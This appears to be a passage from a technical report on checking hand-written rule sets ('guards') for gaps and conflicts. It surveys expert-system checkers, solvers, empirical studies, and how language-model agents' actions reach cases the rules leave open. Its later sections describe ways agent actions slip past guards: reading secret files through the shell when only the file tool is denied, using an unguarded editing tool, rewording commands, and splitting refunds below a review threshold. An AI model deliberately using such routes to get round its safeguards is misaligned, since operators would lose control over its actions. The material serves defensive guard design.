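COVER, from Concordia University in Montréal, looks for missing rules across chains of rules without listing every combination. It combines only fields that appear together in a rule or chain, and it tries small combinations before large ones. Once it reports a combination as uncovered, it skips every larger one that contains it.

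These shortcuts can greatly reduce the number of combinations a program has to check. For a system of 144 rules and 49 fields with three values each, a full table would have 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. Preece and colleagues report that COVER generated about 11,000 combinations. Its reports are also easier to read, because each names only a few fields.

An example from the same survey shows how the shortcuts can make reports imprecise. One rule classifies enrolled people without a bachelor's degree as undergraduates. Another classifies people with a degree who are not enrolled as staff, and a third classifies people with a degree who teach as professors. COVER reports two uncovered combinations, "not enrolled, no degree" and "doesn't teach". The first is exact, but the second is too broad, because an enrolled person without a degree is an undergraduate whether or not they teach. The only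 other people without a rule are those who are enrolled, have a degree and don't teach, such as an ordinary master's student. No rule combines enrolment with teaching, so COVER never tests the two together, and a person has to work out the missing case.

The same thing would happen with the refund guard. R1 combines the amount with the age of the purchase, and R4 combines the age with the type of item, but no rule combines the amount with the type of item. COVER would presumably report every refund between $100 and $500 as uncovered, although the guard decides three of the four cells in that range.

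COVER may miss a gap involving two fields if no rule relates them. Preece defends this shortcut by arguing that combining every field with every other would give users too many meaningless combinations. This seems fair for a medical system with dozens of fields, but for a guard with five or six, a full table is practical and covers every combination.

COVER also runs its fastest checks first. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, divide its checks into three classes. For n rules, finding inputs and conclusions that connect to nothing takes time proportional to n, and comparing pairs of rules takes time proportional to n². Following chains of rules takes roughly bᵈ steps, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. This order also keeps reports short, because if two conflicting rules sit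 at the end of several chains, checking the chains reports the same conflict again for each chain.

### Rules as boxes

*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as geometry. If the three fields of the refund table are the length, width and height of a room, each rule fills a box in that room. R3, for example, fills the whole end of the room beyond $500. Rules conflict where boxes with different decisions overlap, and a gap is any space that no box fills. The calculation is the same for more than three fields, although nobody can picture the room.

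To find empty space, the algorithm moves along one field and stops wherever a box begins or ends. For the amount, it stops at $100 and $500. Only R2 and R4 are present between those stops, so it next moves along the age of the purchase with just those two rules. Up to 30 days, only R2 remains. R2 covers final-sale items, so the space for ordinary items, cell 5, is empty. Beyond 30 days, R2 and R4 together fill the space. The algorithm searches for overlaps in a similar way and reports the rules that are still present together after the last field.

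Because the algorithm stops only at edges, nobody has to divide the amounts into bands beforehand. The algorithm is also fast. Calvanese and colleagues built nine test tables from data on 235,629 loans, each with roughly 500 to 1,500 rules and three to seven fields, and planted errors in 10% of the rules. Checking the largest table on one core of a laptop processor took about 31 seconds for overlaps and 18 seconds for gaps.

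Checkers also differ in how often they report the same overlap. If three rules overlap in one place, a simple program may report the triple, all three pairs, and some of the pairs several times. For one table of 1,492 rules, Calvanese and colleagues found that a method modelled on a commercial product, Signavio, reported 23,115 overlaps. Their own method, which reports only the largest sets of rules that overlap in one place, reported 812.

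They also define a check for "masked" rules, which never take effect because a higher-priority rule applies in every case they cover. This would catch the shop's attempt to allow refunds on faulty final-sale items while R2 still refuses all final-sale refunds. But the check compares only two rules at a time, so it misses rules that are masked only by several others together.

The main limitation of this geometry is that a rule fills a box only if each of its conditions compares a field with fixed values. If the shop refuses any refund larger than the price the customer paid, the rule compares two fields, so its region has a slanted edge and isn't a box.

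### Asking a solver

A *solver* can handle such rules. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes the type most relevant here, an SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3. An SMT solver takes a logical formula that may include numbers and checks whether any values make it true. If some do, the formula is *satisfiable* and the solver returns an example. If none do, the solver returns a proof that the formula can't be true.

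Write cᵢ(e) for "event e meets the condition of rule i" and D(e) for "event e can occur". Two rules i and j with different decisions conflict if this formula is satisfiable:

D(e) ∧ cᵢ(e) ∧ cⱼ(e)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The rules leave a gap if the next formula is satisfiable, where ¬ means "not":

D(e) ∧ ¬c₁(e) ∧ ¬c₂(e) ∧ … ∧ ¬cₙ(e)

Because solvers look for examples, the second query checks that some rule always applies by searching for a case in which none does. If no such case exists, the rules cover every case. *ATA* (2025) uses the same technique to decide claims under written terms and conditions. To prove that the terms cover a customer named Alice, the program checks whether they are compatible with Alice not being covered. If they are not, Alice is covered. If they are, the solver returns a counterexample.

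For the refund guard, D requires only that the amount is above zero and that the age of the purchase is not negative. There are six pairs of rules, but R2 and R4 both refuse, so they cannot conflict. Testing the other five pairs takes five queries, and checking for gaps takes one more. A solver could return the examples below.

| Query | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 both apply | satisfiable | $50, day 0, final-sale |
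| R1 and R3 both apply | unsatisfiable | |
| R1 and R4 both apply | unsatisfiable | |
| R2 and R3 both apply | satisfiable | $501, day 0, final-sale |
| R3 and R4 both apply | satisfiable | $501, day 31, ordinary |
| No rule applies | satisfiable | $101, day 0, ordinary |

The table of cells had four conflicts, but the solver finds only three conflicting pairs because R2 and R3 overlap in both cell 10 and cell 12. If D also rules out final-sale items above $500, the query for R2 and R3 becomes unsatisfiable.

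Calvanese and colleagues object that a general solver gives a yes-or-no answer and does not itself identify the rules that need attention. That is true if the rule author puts the whole rule set into a single query. A separate query for each pair of rules identifies the conflicting ones, and the example it returns shows where they overlap. The objection is stronger for gaps, because "$101, day 0, ordinary" is a single point, and the author has to work out how far the gap extends. The author can write a rule for the region around the example, run the query again, and repeat until the solver returns "unsatisfiable". That result proves that no gap remains among the events that D allows.

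Lyu and Rahmani (2026) ran checks of this kind on rules about a language model's output in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. Their eight hand-written rules have the same form as a guard's rules, but they grade answers for use in training. A language model first fills in ten fields, including the topic of the user's request and whether the answer is a refusal. The rules then assign a grade. For example, if the topic is sensitive, the user wants a method or a list of steps, and the answer is a refusal, the grade is "justified refusal".

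The topic has ten possible values and the other nine fields are yes-or-no, which gives 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations. Lyu and Rahmani used Z3 to test all 25 pairs of rules with different grades and found no conflict, but no rule applies to 476 of the combinations, about 9%. Of these, 384 have the topic "out of scope", which includes subjects such as gambling. On those subjects, the rules grade only answers that neither refuse nor give useful information. The other 92 involve plain questions on sensitive topics, where the user asks for no method and gives no educational, historical or fictional purpose. The 9% is a share of possible combinations and doesn't measure how often actual cases go uncovered.

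### What people have to supply

All these methods need people to list the fields, the values each field can take, and the combinations that cannot occur. For chained rules, people must also state which conclusions are incompatible.

Impossible combinations cause most of the false alarms about gaps. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe note that a full table would need rules for pregnant men and alcoholic infants. Preece and Shinghal describe a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada for which COVER suggested a rule covering a fuse that has not blown but has been replaced, with the voltages still wrong. The system asks about replacing a fuse only if it has blown, so this case never occurs.

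The first run of a checker will suggest many of the impossible combinations, so people don't have to think of them all in advance. The ONCOCIN checker once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no fields were different values of a single field.

A wrong declaration does more harm than a missing one, which only produces a report that somebody has to dismiss. If the shop declares that it never sells final-sale items above $500 and later marks down a $900 coat, the checker will still report no conflict between R2 and R3.

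The most serious omission is a field that nobody has declared. Preece regards the inability to detect this as a fundamental limitation of all such checkers, since they can inspect the existing rules but not the real world. Suppose the shop starts selling in British pounds as well as dollars. A refund of £90 is worth more than $100, but the amount field contains just 90, so R1 allows the refund. Because no rule mentions currency, every method described above will give the same results as before.

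Declaring the currency field isn't enough by itself. With two currencies, the refund table has 24 cells instead of 12, but the new cells repeat the old ones, because a rule that doesn't mention a field applies whatever its value. COVER's check for declared inputs that no rule uses would help. TEIRESIAS, an earlier program for MYCIN's rules, could help once some of the shop's rules test the currency. It compared each new rule with existing rules on the same subject and suggested conditions that the author might have forgotten. Both checks work only after somebody at the shop has realised that currency matters.

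## What such checks found in working rule sets, and what they missed

A checker can prove that no rule covers a refund of $200, but it can't determine whether that gap is a mistake. To find out how useful checkers are, researchers have run them on finished systems and investigated the problems they reported. They have also planted faults in a system and counted how many the checkers found. Preece surveyed this evidence in *Building the Right System Right* and knew of only five studies, all from the 1990s. A later version of the survey, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, relies on the same five. All five concern expert systems, so their results apply only partly to guards.

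### What COVER found in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER, the checker from Concordia University, on five expert systems. The developers had already tested all five and delivered them to users, so ordinary testing had missed any fault that COVER found. The table shows the totals from Preece's survey, which covers four of the systems. The sizes come from *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet.

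| System | Purpose | Rules | Declarations | Redundancies | Conflicts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU-FDIR | finding faults in an astronaut's jetpack | 105 | 65 | 10 | none | none |
| TAPES | recommending adhesive tape | 150 | 80 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | planning health care | 350 | 55 | 5 | 40 | 17 |
| DMS1 | diagnosing faults for Bell Canada | 550 | 510 | 7 | 10 | none |

Declarations state, for example, which inputs exist and which conclusions exclude each other. Preece counts rules and declarations together as "objects", so DISPLAN has 405 and DMS1 has 1,060.

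Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since DISPLAN had about one conflict for every nine rules and DMS1 had one for every 55. Preece and Shinghal suggest that the way DISPLAN's rules were written played a part. Many of them apply to any service or any category, and a rule writer can easily overlook one of the cases that such a rule covers. For example, one rule concluded that a homeless patient was not going home. Another concluded that every category in the home assessment was irrelevant for a homeless patient. "Going home" was one of those categories, so DISPLAN could give it two values, "no" and "irrelevant". A guard rule that applies to any tool or any recipient could cause the same kind of conflict.

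Redundant rules can be a sign of an unfinished edit. DISPLAN's developers introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment after they had written some of the rules. They left an older rule about patients' mental state, although two other rules now led to the same conclusion. The leftover rule did no harm at the time, but someone who later changed the newer rules might not have known it was there.

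In an earlier survey, Preece reports that COVER's simplest checks revealed the highest percentage of faults. These checks look for loose ends, such as an input that no rule uses or a condition that no input can satisfy. In the shop's guard, such a check would catch a rule that tests for "final sale" when the sales records use "final-sale".

### When a report is not a fault

Preece and Shinghal checked which of the anomalies reported by COVER revealed actual errors. Many did, but some kinds of report were often harmless. COVER flagged loops that the designers had intended, and missing rules for situations where the system was supposed to do nothing. It also flagged general rules that overlapped with more specific ones, even where the system would always try the specific rule first.

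DMS1 has an example of such an overlap. One rule applies when four particular warning lamps are lit. Another tests only three of those lamps and recommends replacing fewer parts. Both rules match when all four lamps are lit, but DMS1 uses whichever matching rule comes first, and its developers had put the four-lamp rule first. COVER did not take this ordering into account, so it reported the pair. Adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the second rule would have removed the overlap, but the developers decided against it because it would have made the rules more complicated.

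It isn't entirely clear which reports the totals in the table include. Preece's survey describes them as anomalies and lists no gaps for DMS1. But COVER reported a missing rule in that system, for the impossible case of the replaced fuse, so the survey seems to have left out at least some of the harmless reports. "None" for DMS1 therefore probably means that COVER found no gap that needed a new rule, not that it reported nothing.

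Even a reliable count of faults would not give the uncovered rate. The 17 gaps in DISPLAN might have affected several patients a day or one a year. Preece and Shinghal analysed the rules but didn't record which patients came in.

Boeing's experience with a different checker, KB-Reducer, is consistent with the Concordia results. Preece reports that it revealed a variety of faults in seven of the company's systems, but doesn't say how many faults it found.

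### The same program under test

The jetpack program in the table is especially informative because another group had already examined it in more depth. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) checked its rules and also ran it on thousands of inputs. The program was a NASA prototype for monitoring the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 thrusters that astronauts wore on spacewalks. It compared the astronaut's commands with the signals sent to the thruster valves and reported a fault if they didn't match.

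Rushby and Crow used a checking utility, text searches and their own reading to examine the rules. They found:

- four conclusions that no rule ever used;
- two different rules with the same name;
- a rule that wrote "thruster" where others expected "thrusters";
- four rules about the gyroscope that required the automatic attitude hold to be off when it should have been on.

COVER also reported one of the four gyroscope rules. Its conditions contradicted each other, so the rule could never apply.

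For the tests, Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into eleven classes that the program ought to handle differently. It failed in four. If the astronaut gave no command, the program looped endlessly. In two other classes, it reported a joint failure before it finished checking both sides of the jetpack.

The fourth failure was a gap, because no rule applied when the astronaut gave two or more commands at once. The program then reported that everything was working, whatever the thrusters were doing. Its documentation included the assumption that only one command would arrive at a time, but no rule checked this. Rushby and Crow also tried a single command with switch settings that made no sense together. One side of the jetpack used only one of the two thrusters it needed, and the program reported that both sides were fine.

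Preece's table shows no gaps for this program. Preece and Shinghal don't explain why, but the program's default is a likely reason. The program reports a fault only when a rule applies, so healthy equipment matches no rule. A combination without a rule therefore looks like one of the "do nothing" cases that people dismiss as harmless. The assumption of one command at a time may also have led somebody to declare the other combinations impossible. Either mistake could happen with a guard that allows by default, because nothing in the rules distinguishes an action the author meant to allow from one the author forgot.

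Rushby and Crow also found that the program failed completely when they reordered its rules in certain ways. The rules had equal priority, and the programming language's manual warned that the order among such rules was not guaranteed. The program worked only because that version of the software happened to keep the rules in the order they were written. The programmers seem to have believed that earlier rules always took precedence, and nothing they saw would have corrected them as long as they used the same software.

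Part of the trouble was the length of the rule set. Rushby and Crow rewrote 97 of the 104 rules they had counted, which took up 1,467 lines, as a BASIC program of about 100 lines. Experimenting with the short version helped them notice how poorly the original handled abnormal inputs.

None of these faults were planted, so nobody knows how many others the program contained. The share of faults that each method found therefore can't be calculated.

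### Minnesota: 41 rules and a weak checker

Planting faults solves this problem because the researchers know how many they planted. Preece describes the earliest such experiment in the survey, by Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai of the University of Minnesota in 1992. They used a 41-rule system for computer-chip manufacturing and planted the kinds of faults that people make when specifying, designing and programming a system. The table gives the share of faults that each method found.

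| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Programming faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checking | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests chosen to exercise the program's parts | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests chosen from its required functions | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Static checking did worst in every column, but Preece gives two reasons why the comparison was unfair. The system was small enough for the researchers to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with an industrial system. The checker was also very basic. It only compared pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy, and didn't check for missing rules.

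Many guards share the advantage that testing had in this experiment. The refund guard has only twelve cells, so the shop can write down the right decision for each cell and compare it with the guard's decision. That would reveal wrong decisions as well as gaps and conflicts. An organisation with a small guard may therefore learn more from the Minnesota results than one with a large expert system.

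Even here, tests based on the required functions missed 38% of the programming faults. Kirani and colleagues did not report which faults more than one method found, so their results can't show how much combining methods would have helped.

### SAIC: people with and without tools

Miller, Hayes and Mirsky (1995), in *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, studied how much a checker's report helps the person who reads it and decides what to do. The engineering company SAIC carried out the work as a joint project of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute. Twenty people from nuclear utilities, the regulator's training centre, a university and two companies spent three days looking for faults in two real expert systems. One system tracked emergency procedures at a boiling water reactor, and the other assessed the safety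 of a pressurised water reactor.

Ten people worked on each system. Five used the best available manual methods, and the other five also had the results of an automated tool, either VERITE (an enhanced version of COVER) or MetaCheck. MetaCheck did not exist as a working program, so the researchers simulated its output using additional engineering information about the two systems.

According to Preece, groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18% less time, and reported half as many false faults. Groups with VERITE found 59% of the planted faults and groups with MetaCheck found 69%, which implies that groups without a tool found only about a third.

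The experiment provides good evidence that a checker is better than careful reading alone, which matters because reading was the most common method among developers at the time. But the groups were very small, and people with a real tool still missed about four faults in ten. MetaCheck's better result suggests that a checker works better when it has more information about the system's purpose. But nobody built MetaCheck, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to collect that information and put it into a form a program can use. Miller and colleagues also didn't compare the tools with testing.

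### Savoie: which faults each tool catches

The most detailed results come from Preece, Talbot and Vignollet. They used GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitors batteries on satellites in low orbit for the European Space Agency. An excessive discharge can, in extreme cases, destroy the satellite. People with experience of building similar systems each planted about 25 faults in their own copy of GIBUS, without considering what the tools could detect.

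Preece and colleagues then ran three tools on each of the three copies: a consistency checker that looked for conflicts, redundancies and malformed rules; a simple completeness checker; and a test case generator. This table shows the total results for all three copies.

| Planted fault | Number | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Tests | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
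| Wrong object | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong field | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong value (other than a number) | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Missing conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Typing or editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **77** | **30** | **26** | **25** | **55** |

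Together, the tools found 71% of the faults, but the share varied from 62% in one copy to 85% in another. The tools and the original rules were the same each time, so the difference came from the faults people planted. Any such percentage depends partly on how closely the planted faults resemble the ones authors really make.

The tools complemented each other. Of the 55 faults, 31 were each found by only one tool: 13 by the completeness checker, 10 by the tests and 8 by the consistency checker. At least two tools found each of the other 24 (44%). Preece's later survey gives this overlap as less than 29%, which doesn't match the original counts.

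#### Wrong numbers

Nine of the ten wrong numbers went unnoticed. The two checkers could not detect them. The tests could have found more, but they used random values instead of values at the limits in the rules, where a wrong number is most likely to change the answer.

This result may be a concern for guards, which contain many numbers, but a guard's rules often meet at a number, and a full table of cells can then reveal a slip in one of them. For example, R4 refuses ordinary items after 30 days. If somebody types 300 instead of 30 in that rule, no rule covers ordinary purchases of up to $500 that are between 31 and 300 days old, and a checker that looks for uncovered cells will report them. But if the shop's policy allows 60 days and the author thought it was 30, the author will have used 30 in both R1 and R4. The two rules then fit together, and no checker can detect the error.

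#### Deleted rules

The completeness checker found five of the six deleted rules, which neither of the other tools could detect. It had a list of which fields should be inputs, intermediate steps or final results. If deleting a rule left a field that no other rule concluded, the checker flagged the change in that field's role. It didn't look for uncovered combinations of values.

This method depends on chains of rules, so it would do little for the refund guard. If the shop deleted any one of the guard's four rules, the other three would still test the same fields. The more thorough search for empty cells would work much better. Without R3, for instance, it would find that no rule covers recent purchases of ordinary items above $500.

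#### The cost of using the tools

Preece and colleagues also recorded that interpreting the results for each copy of GIBUS took them about two hours for the consistency checker, half a day for the completeness checker and two days for the tests. The consistency checker identified the faulty rule and the part of it that was wrong. A failed test showed only that an answer was wrong, and the cause might lie several rules further back. In one copy, a set of 38 test cases even revealed fewer faults than a set of 29.

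These times leave out some of the hardest work. The researchers had the original, correct version of GIBUS, which they used for the right answers to the tests and the expected role of each field. They ignored any anomaly that also appeared in the correct version. A company writing a new guard has no such version, so its staff would have to work out the right answers and investigate the false alarms themselves. However, the researchers could not consult experts on satellite batteries, who might have recognised some faults more quickly.

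### Firewalls and business tables

More recent evidence comes from other kinds of hand-written rules, of which firewall rules are probably the most similar to today's guards. A firewall has a list of rules that allow or block network traffic, and it usually applies the first one that matches. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool checked the rule sets of 37 corporate firewalls for twelve kinds of serious mistake. Many of the rule sets broke well-established security guidelines, and the more complex ones tended to contain more mistakes.

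In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), Wool repeated the work with a larger sample and products from two manufacturers, and both findings held. Unlike the first study, this one did not suggest that newer versions of the software came with fewer mistakes.

The rule sets Wool studied are valuable evidence because they protected real companies. But Wool looked for rules that let in dangerous traffic, and such a rule can be consistent with all the others. The results support the view that people often write poor rules, especially when there are many of them, but they don't show how often the rules leave gaps or contradict each other.

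For business decision tables, the best measurements are of how fast the checks run. Calvanese and colleagues themselves planted the errors in their loan tables, so their experiment doesn't show how many errors a bank's own staff would have made.

### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Hospitals use hand-written rules to alert doctors, for example when a patient is due for a test. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four failures of such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A reminder to monitor thyroid function in patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after somebody changed the drug's internal identifier in another system. A reminder to screen children for lead stopped working after an accidental edit. The other two failures produced unnecessary alerts, including advice to start a drug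 such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one.

Such failures seem to be common. Wright and colleagues also surveyed the doctors and managers in charge of hospitals' information systems. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. These figures don't measure the proportion of alerts or patients affected.

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright and colleagues collected 68 alert malfunctions from 14 sites in the United States. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building a rule or in its basic idea, and new codes or terms that the rule didn't take into account. Hospitals most often learned of a problem from a user's report. This probably makes missing alerts harder to discover than unnecessary ones, since a doctor is unlikely to report a reminder that never appeared.

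The amiodarone rule shows why rule sets need to be checked more than once. Nobody had changed the rule, and it didn't conflict with any other. Checking it again would have revealed the problem only if the checker had an up-to-date list of drug identifiers. With that list, even one of COVER's simplest checks could have reported that the rule had a condition no patient's record would ever satisfy.

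## How often a language model reaches a case the rules leave open

An expert system mostly worked on inputs that its developers had defined in advance. ONCOCIN's rules, for example, tested whether the blood counts allowed a full dose, and its users supplied the counts. A language model writes sentences and tool calls, and nobody can list beforehand everything they might contain. A parser has to turn each output into field values before the guard can apply any rule. A guard with sound rules can still fail if the parser gets a value wrong or can't find it. Even when the parser works, the model may propose something the rule writer never considered.

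### Turning an output into fields

Tool calls are easier to parse than free text because their values are already labeled, but a call may not include all the information needed to apply the rules. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the airline's cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, but enforcing the rule that customers may cancel only their own tickets also requires knowing who is asking. To enforce such rules, Hong and colleagues had to add parameters to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools.

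A value can also be in a field the parser doesn't read. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes a small program that checked where a coding agent was about to edit. The agent was allowed to change the source code and its tests, but not the application's settings. The program looked for the file's location in the field named in the documentation, didn't find it there, and blocked an edit to a permitted file. Eisele fixed this by making the program accept several field names. The mistake did no harm because the program blocked any call it couldn't read. If it had allowed those calls, every edit would have gone unchecked, and Eisele might not have noticed.

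Free text is harder for rules to check. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that translated, from Japanese to English, reports of side effects that the drug company GSK had received. A rule sent a translation for correction if a drug name appeared in only one of the two texts. A parser found the names by searching both texts for entries in a drug dictionary, so it couldn't find misspelled names. If a translation spelled a drug's name correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in another, the correct spelling satisfied the rule and the error got through.

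By contrast, a similar rule for side effects left many terms unmatched, even in human translations. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because side effects often have ordinary names, which people can translate in several ways.

Some guards use a model as the parser. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, describes one from the company Agent Approve. Its rules are short descriptions, such as "permanently deletes data". A model reads each tool call and estimates the probability that each rule applies, and fixed code then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. This handles varied wording much better, but the model can judge only the text it receives. Beno tested 20 very long actions, first in full and then cut to their first 16 kilobytes. Ten models recognised every hazard in the full versions but only 65% in the shortened ones.

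When counting gaps, a wrong value is worse than a missing one. If the parser reads a $1,200 refund as $1, the event falls in a cell that R1 covers, so the shop pays the refund and the log shows a normal decision.

### Ordinary routes into a gap

The simplest gap arises when a command or name is worded differently from the rule. Anthropic gives several examples in its Claude Code documentation. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match if the agent puts an option between the two words. A rule about the model "opus" matches that short name but not the model's full identifier. Copying a tool's name from the screen can also produce a rule that doesn't match, because the tool shown as "Stop Task" is named "TaskStop". Anthropic warns that a rule about commands covers the form Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program.

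If an allow rule misses a case it was meant to cover, the user may have to approve something harmless. If a deny rule misses one, the action goes to the remaining rules and then to the default, which may allow it. Software can prevent some of these misses by converting equivalent forms into one before it applies the rules. Claude Code does this for common abbreviations in PowerShell, the Windows command language.

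The assistant can also split one action into several. Suppose a customer returns a $300 coat and $400 boots from the same recent order, and neither is final-sale. If the assistant proposes one refund of $700, R3 sends it to a person. If it proposes a separate refund for each item, both fall into cell 5, where the shop has no rule. Refunding items one by one is a natural way to do the job, not an attempt to avoid R3. If the order had contained seven pairs of $100 shoes, R1 would have paid all seven refunds without anyone checking the total. To prevent this, the shop needs a field for the total refunded on the order, and the guard has to keep a record of earlier refunds.

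Shell commands have a related problem, because one line can contain several commands. Claude Code splits such a line at the usual separators. It runs the line without asking only if every part is allowed, and applies a deny rule if any part matches it. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval.

A model also commonly reaches a case the rules leave open by using a tool that the rule writer forgot. Before Eisele had trouble with field names, the same program had missed two edits because Eisele had attached it to "write_file" and the agent made its changes with "apply_diff". The edits were the ones Eisele had asked for, so the only sign of a problem was in the list of tool calls. Eisele then attached the program to four editing tools, which still left out shell commands.

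*Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* (jankovd) describes a similar experience with more at stake. The project's settings denied access to folders of passwords and keys, but those rules applied only to the tool for reading files, and the agent could also read files through the shell. The University of Vermont warns users that a control on one of these paths doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic has since extended its file rules to the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading or writing files, but the rules still don't apply to a script that opens a file itself.

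The same thing can happen without any mistake in the original rules. If the shop gives its assistant a new tool for issuing gift cards, all four refund rules stay correct, but none of them covers gift cards.

Finally, the model may do something that nobody thought of as an action. An assistant might tell a customer, "We'll collect the wardrobe free of charge." This involves no tool call or amount for a guard to check, but the customer may reasonably expect the shop to keep the promise. Hong and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. A guard on refunds would not have helped, and a static check of its rules would not have revealed the problem, because a checker can only report on fields that someone has declared.

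### When the item type is unknown

Missing values are probably the easiest route to analyse, because the author can add "unknown" to a field's list of values. The refund table had two kinds of item, ordinary and final-sale. Adding "unknown" as a third kind increases the number of cells from 12 to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. The table below shows the six new cells.

| Amount | Age of purchase | Rules that apply | Result |
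|---|---|---|---|
| up to $100 | up to 30 days | R1 | allow |
| up to $100 | older | none | **gap** |
| $100 to $500 | up to 30 days | none | **gap** |
| $100 to $500 | older | none | **gap** |
| above $500 | up to 30 days | R3 | send to a person |
| above $500 | older | R3 | send to a person |

The guard now has four gaps instead of one. R2 applies only to final-sale items and R4 only to ordinary ones, so neither applies when an item's type is unknown.

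The number of gaps depends on the wording of the rules. R4 refuses refunds on purchases that are "older than 30 days and ordinary". An author might just as easily have written "older than 30 days and not final-sale". The two versions give the same results in the original 12 cells. But the guard that Nguyen and colleagues built treats "unknown" as a value like any other, so an unknown item satisfies "not final-sale" unless the author excludes it. With the second wording, R4 would close two of the three new gaps by refusing, but it would also overlap with R3 in the last row, which would raise the number of conflicts from four to five.

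The shop can't easily justify refusing a customer because the item's type is unknown. It could add a fifth rule that sends every unknown item to a person. This would close all three new gaps but conflict with R1 in the first row, so the shop would have to give the new rule precedence. A better solution, where possible, is for the guard to look up the item's type in the sales records instead of relying on the model for it.

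Records can have missing values too. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a system that divides a prescription's directions into nine parts, such as the verb and the dose. The system compares these parts with a catalogue of medicines and stops if they disagree, for example if the directions for a tablet say "apply" instead of "take". But for some medicines, the catalogue has values for only a few of the nine parts, so this check can't detect errors in the others.

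A coding agent's tool call may not contain enough information to decide whether a rule applies. For example, one of Beno's rules concerns sending code outside the project. If a command sends code to "origin", a nickname for a storage location, you can't tell from the command whether that location belongs to the project. In Beno's main test, 1.5% of the judgements about whether a rule applied to a call were either impossible to make or excluded. This figure doesn't estimate the rate in real use, because the test deliberately included calls with missing information.

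### The uncovered rate

To calculate the uncovered rate U, write P(e) for the probability that the next event is e, and G for the set of events that no rule covers. U is the sum of the probabilities of all the events in G:

U = Σ P(e), for all e in G

Calculating with cells is easier. If cell 5 is the only gap and p₅ is the share of refund requests that fall into it, then U = p₅.

Cell 5 is one of 12 cells, but it could receive far more than a twelfth of the requests. Suppose 22% of a clothes shop's refund requests are for ordinary items that cost between $100 and $500 and were bought within the last month. (The figure is invented but plausible.) The uncovered rate is then 22%, and if the shop handles 5,000 requests a month, 1,100 of them get the default. A bookshop with the same rules might have an uncovered rate of 0.1%.

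Adding cells can also make a guard look much worse than it is. With 18 cells, the share of cells that are gaps more than doubles, but if the parser fails to find the item type in 2% of requests, the three new gaps add at most two percentage points to the uncovered rate.

The model also affects how often each cell comes up. One model might offer customers a full refund while another first offers half, which would move many requests from one amount band to another. The uncovered rate is therefore specific to one combination of guard, parser, model and users.

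### Estimating the rate from a sample

An operator can estimate the uncovered rate by running a sample of outputs through the parser and the rules and calculating the fraction that match no rule. If every output in the sample matches a rule, the true rate may still be above zero, but the sample limits how high it could plausibly be.

If the true rate is U and the outputs are independent, the probability that n outputs contain no uncovered case is (1 − U)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of U that makes this probability 5%:

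(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 3,000 outputs is an uncovered case, the upper bound on the rate of such cases is about 0.1%. At that rate, a company that produces 200,000 outputs a day could have up to 200 uncovered cases a day. The table gives the bounds for other sample sizes.

| Outputs checked, none uncovered | 95% upper bound | Possible uncovered cases per day at 200,000 outputs |
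|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The outputs have to be independent, and outputs from the same conversation usually aren't. If the 3,000 outputs come from 300 conversations and each conversation stays on one kind of purchase, the sample is little more informative than 300 independent outputs, and the upper bound is closer to 1%. Beno dealt with this by calculating margins of error from whole groups of related tool calls instead of individual calls.

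This method doesn't work if the rules end with a catch-all, because the count is then always zero. The operator can instead estimate how often the next output will fall into a cell that hasn't come up before, using a method that the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. It needs only the size of the sample, N, and the number of cells that appear in it exactly once, N₁:

share of next outputs in unseen cells ≈ N₁/N

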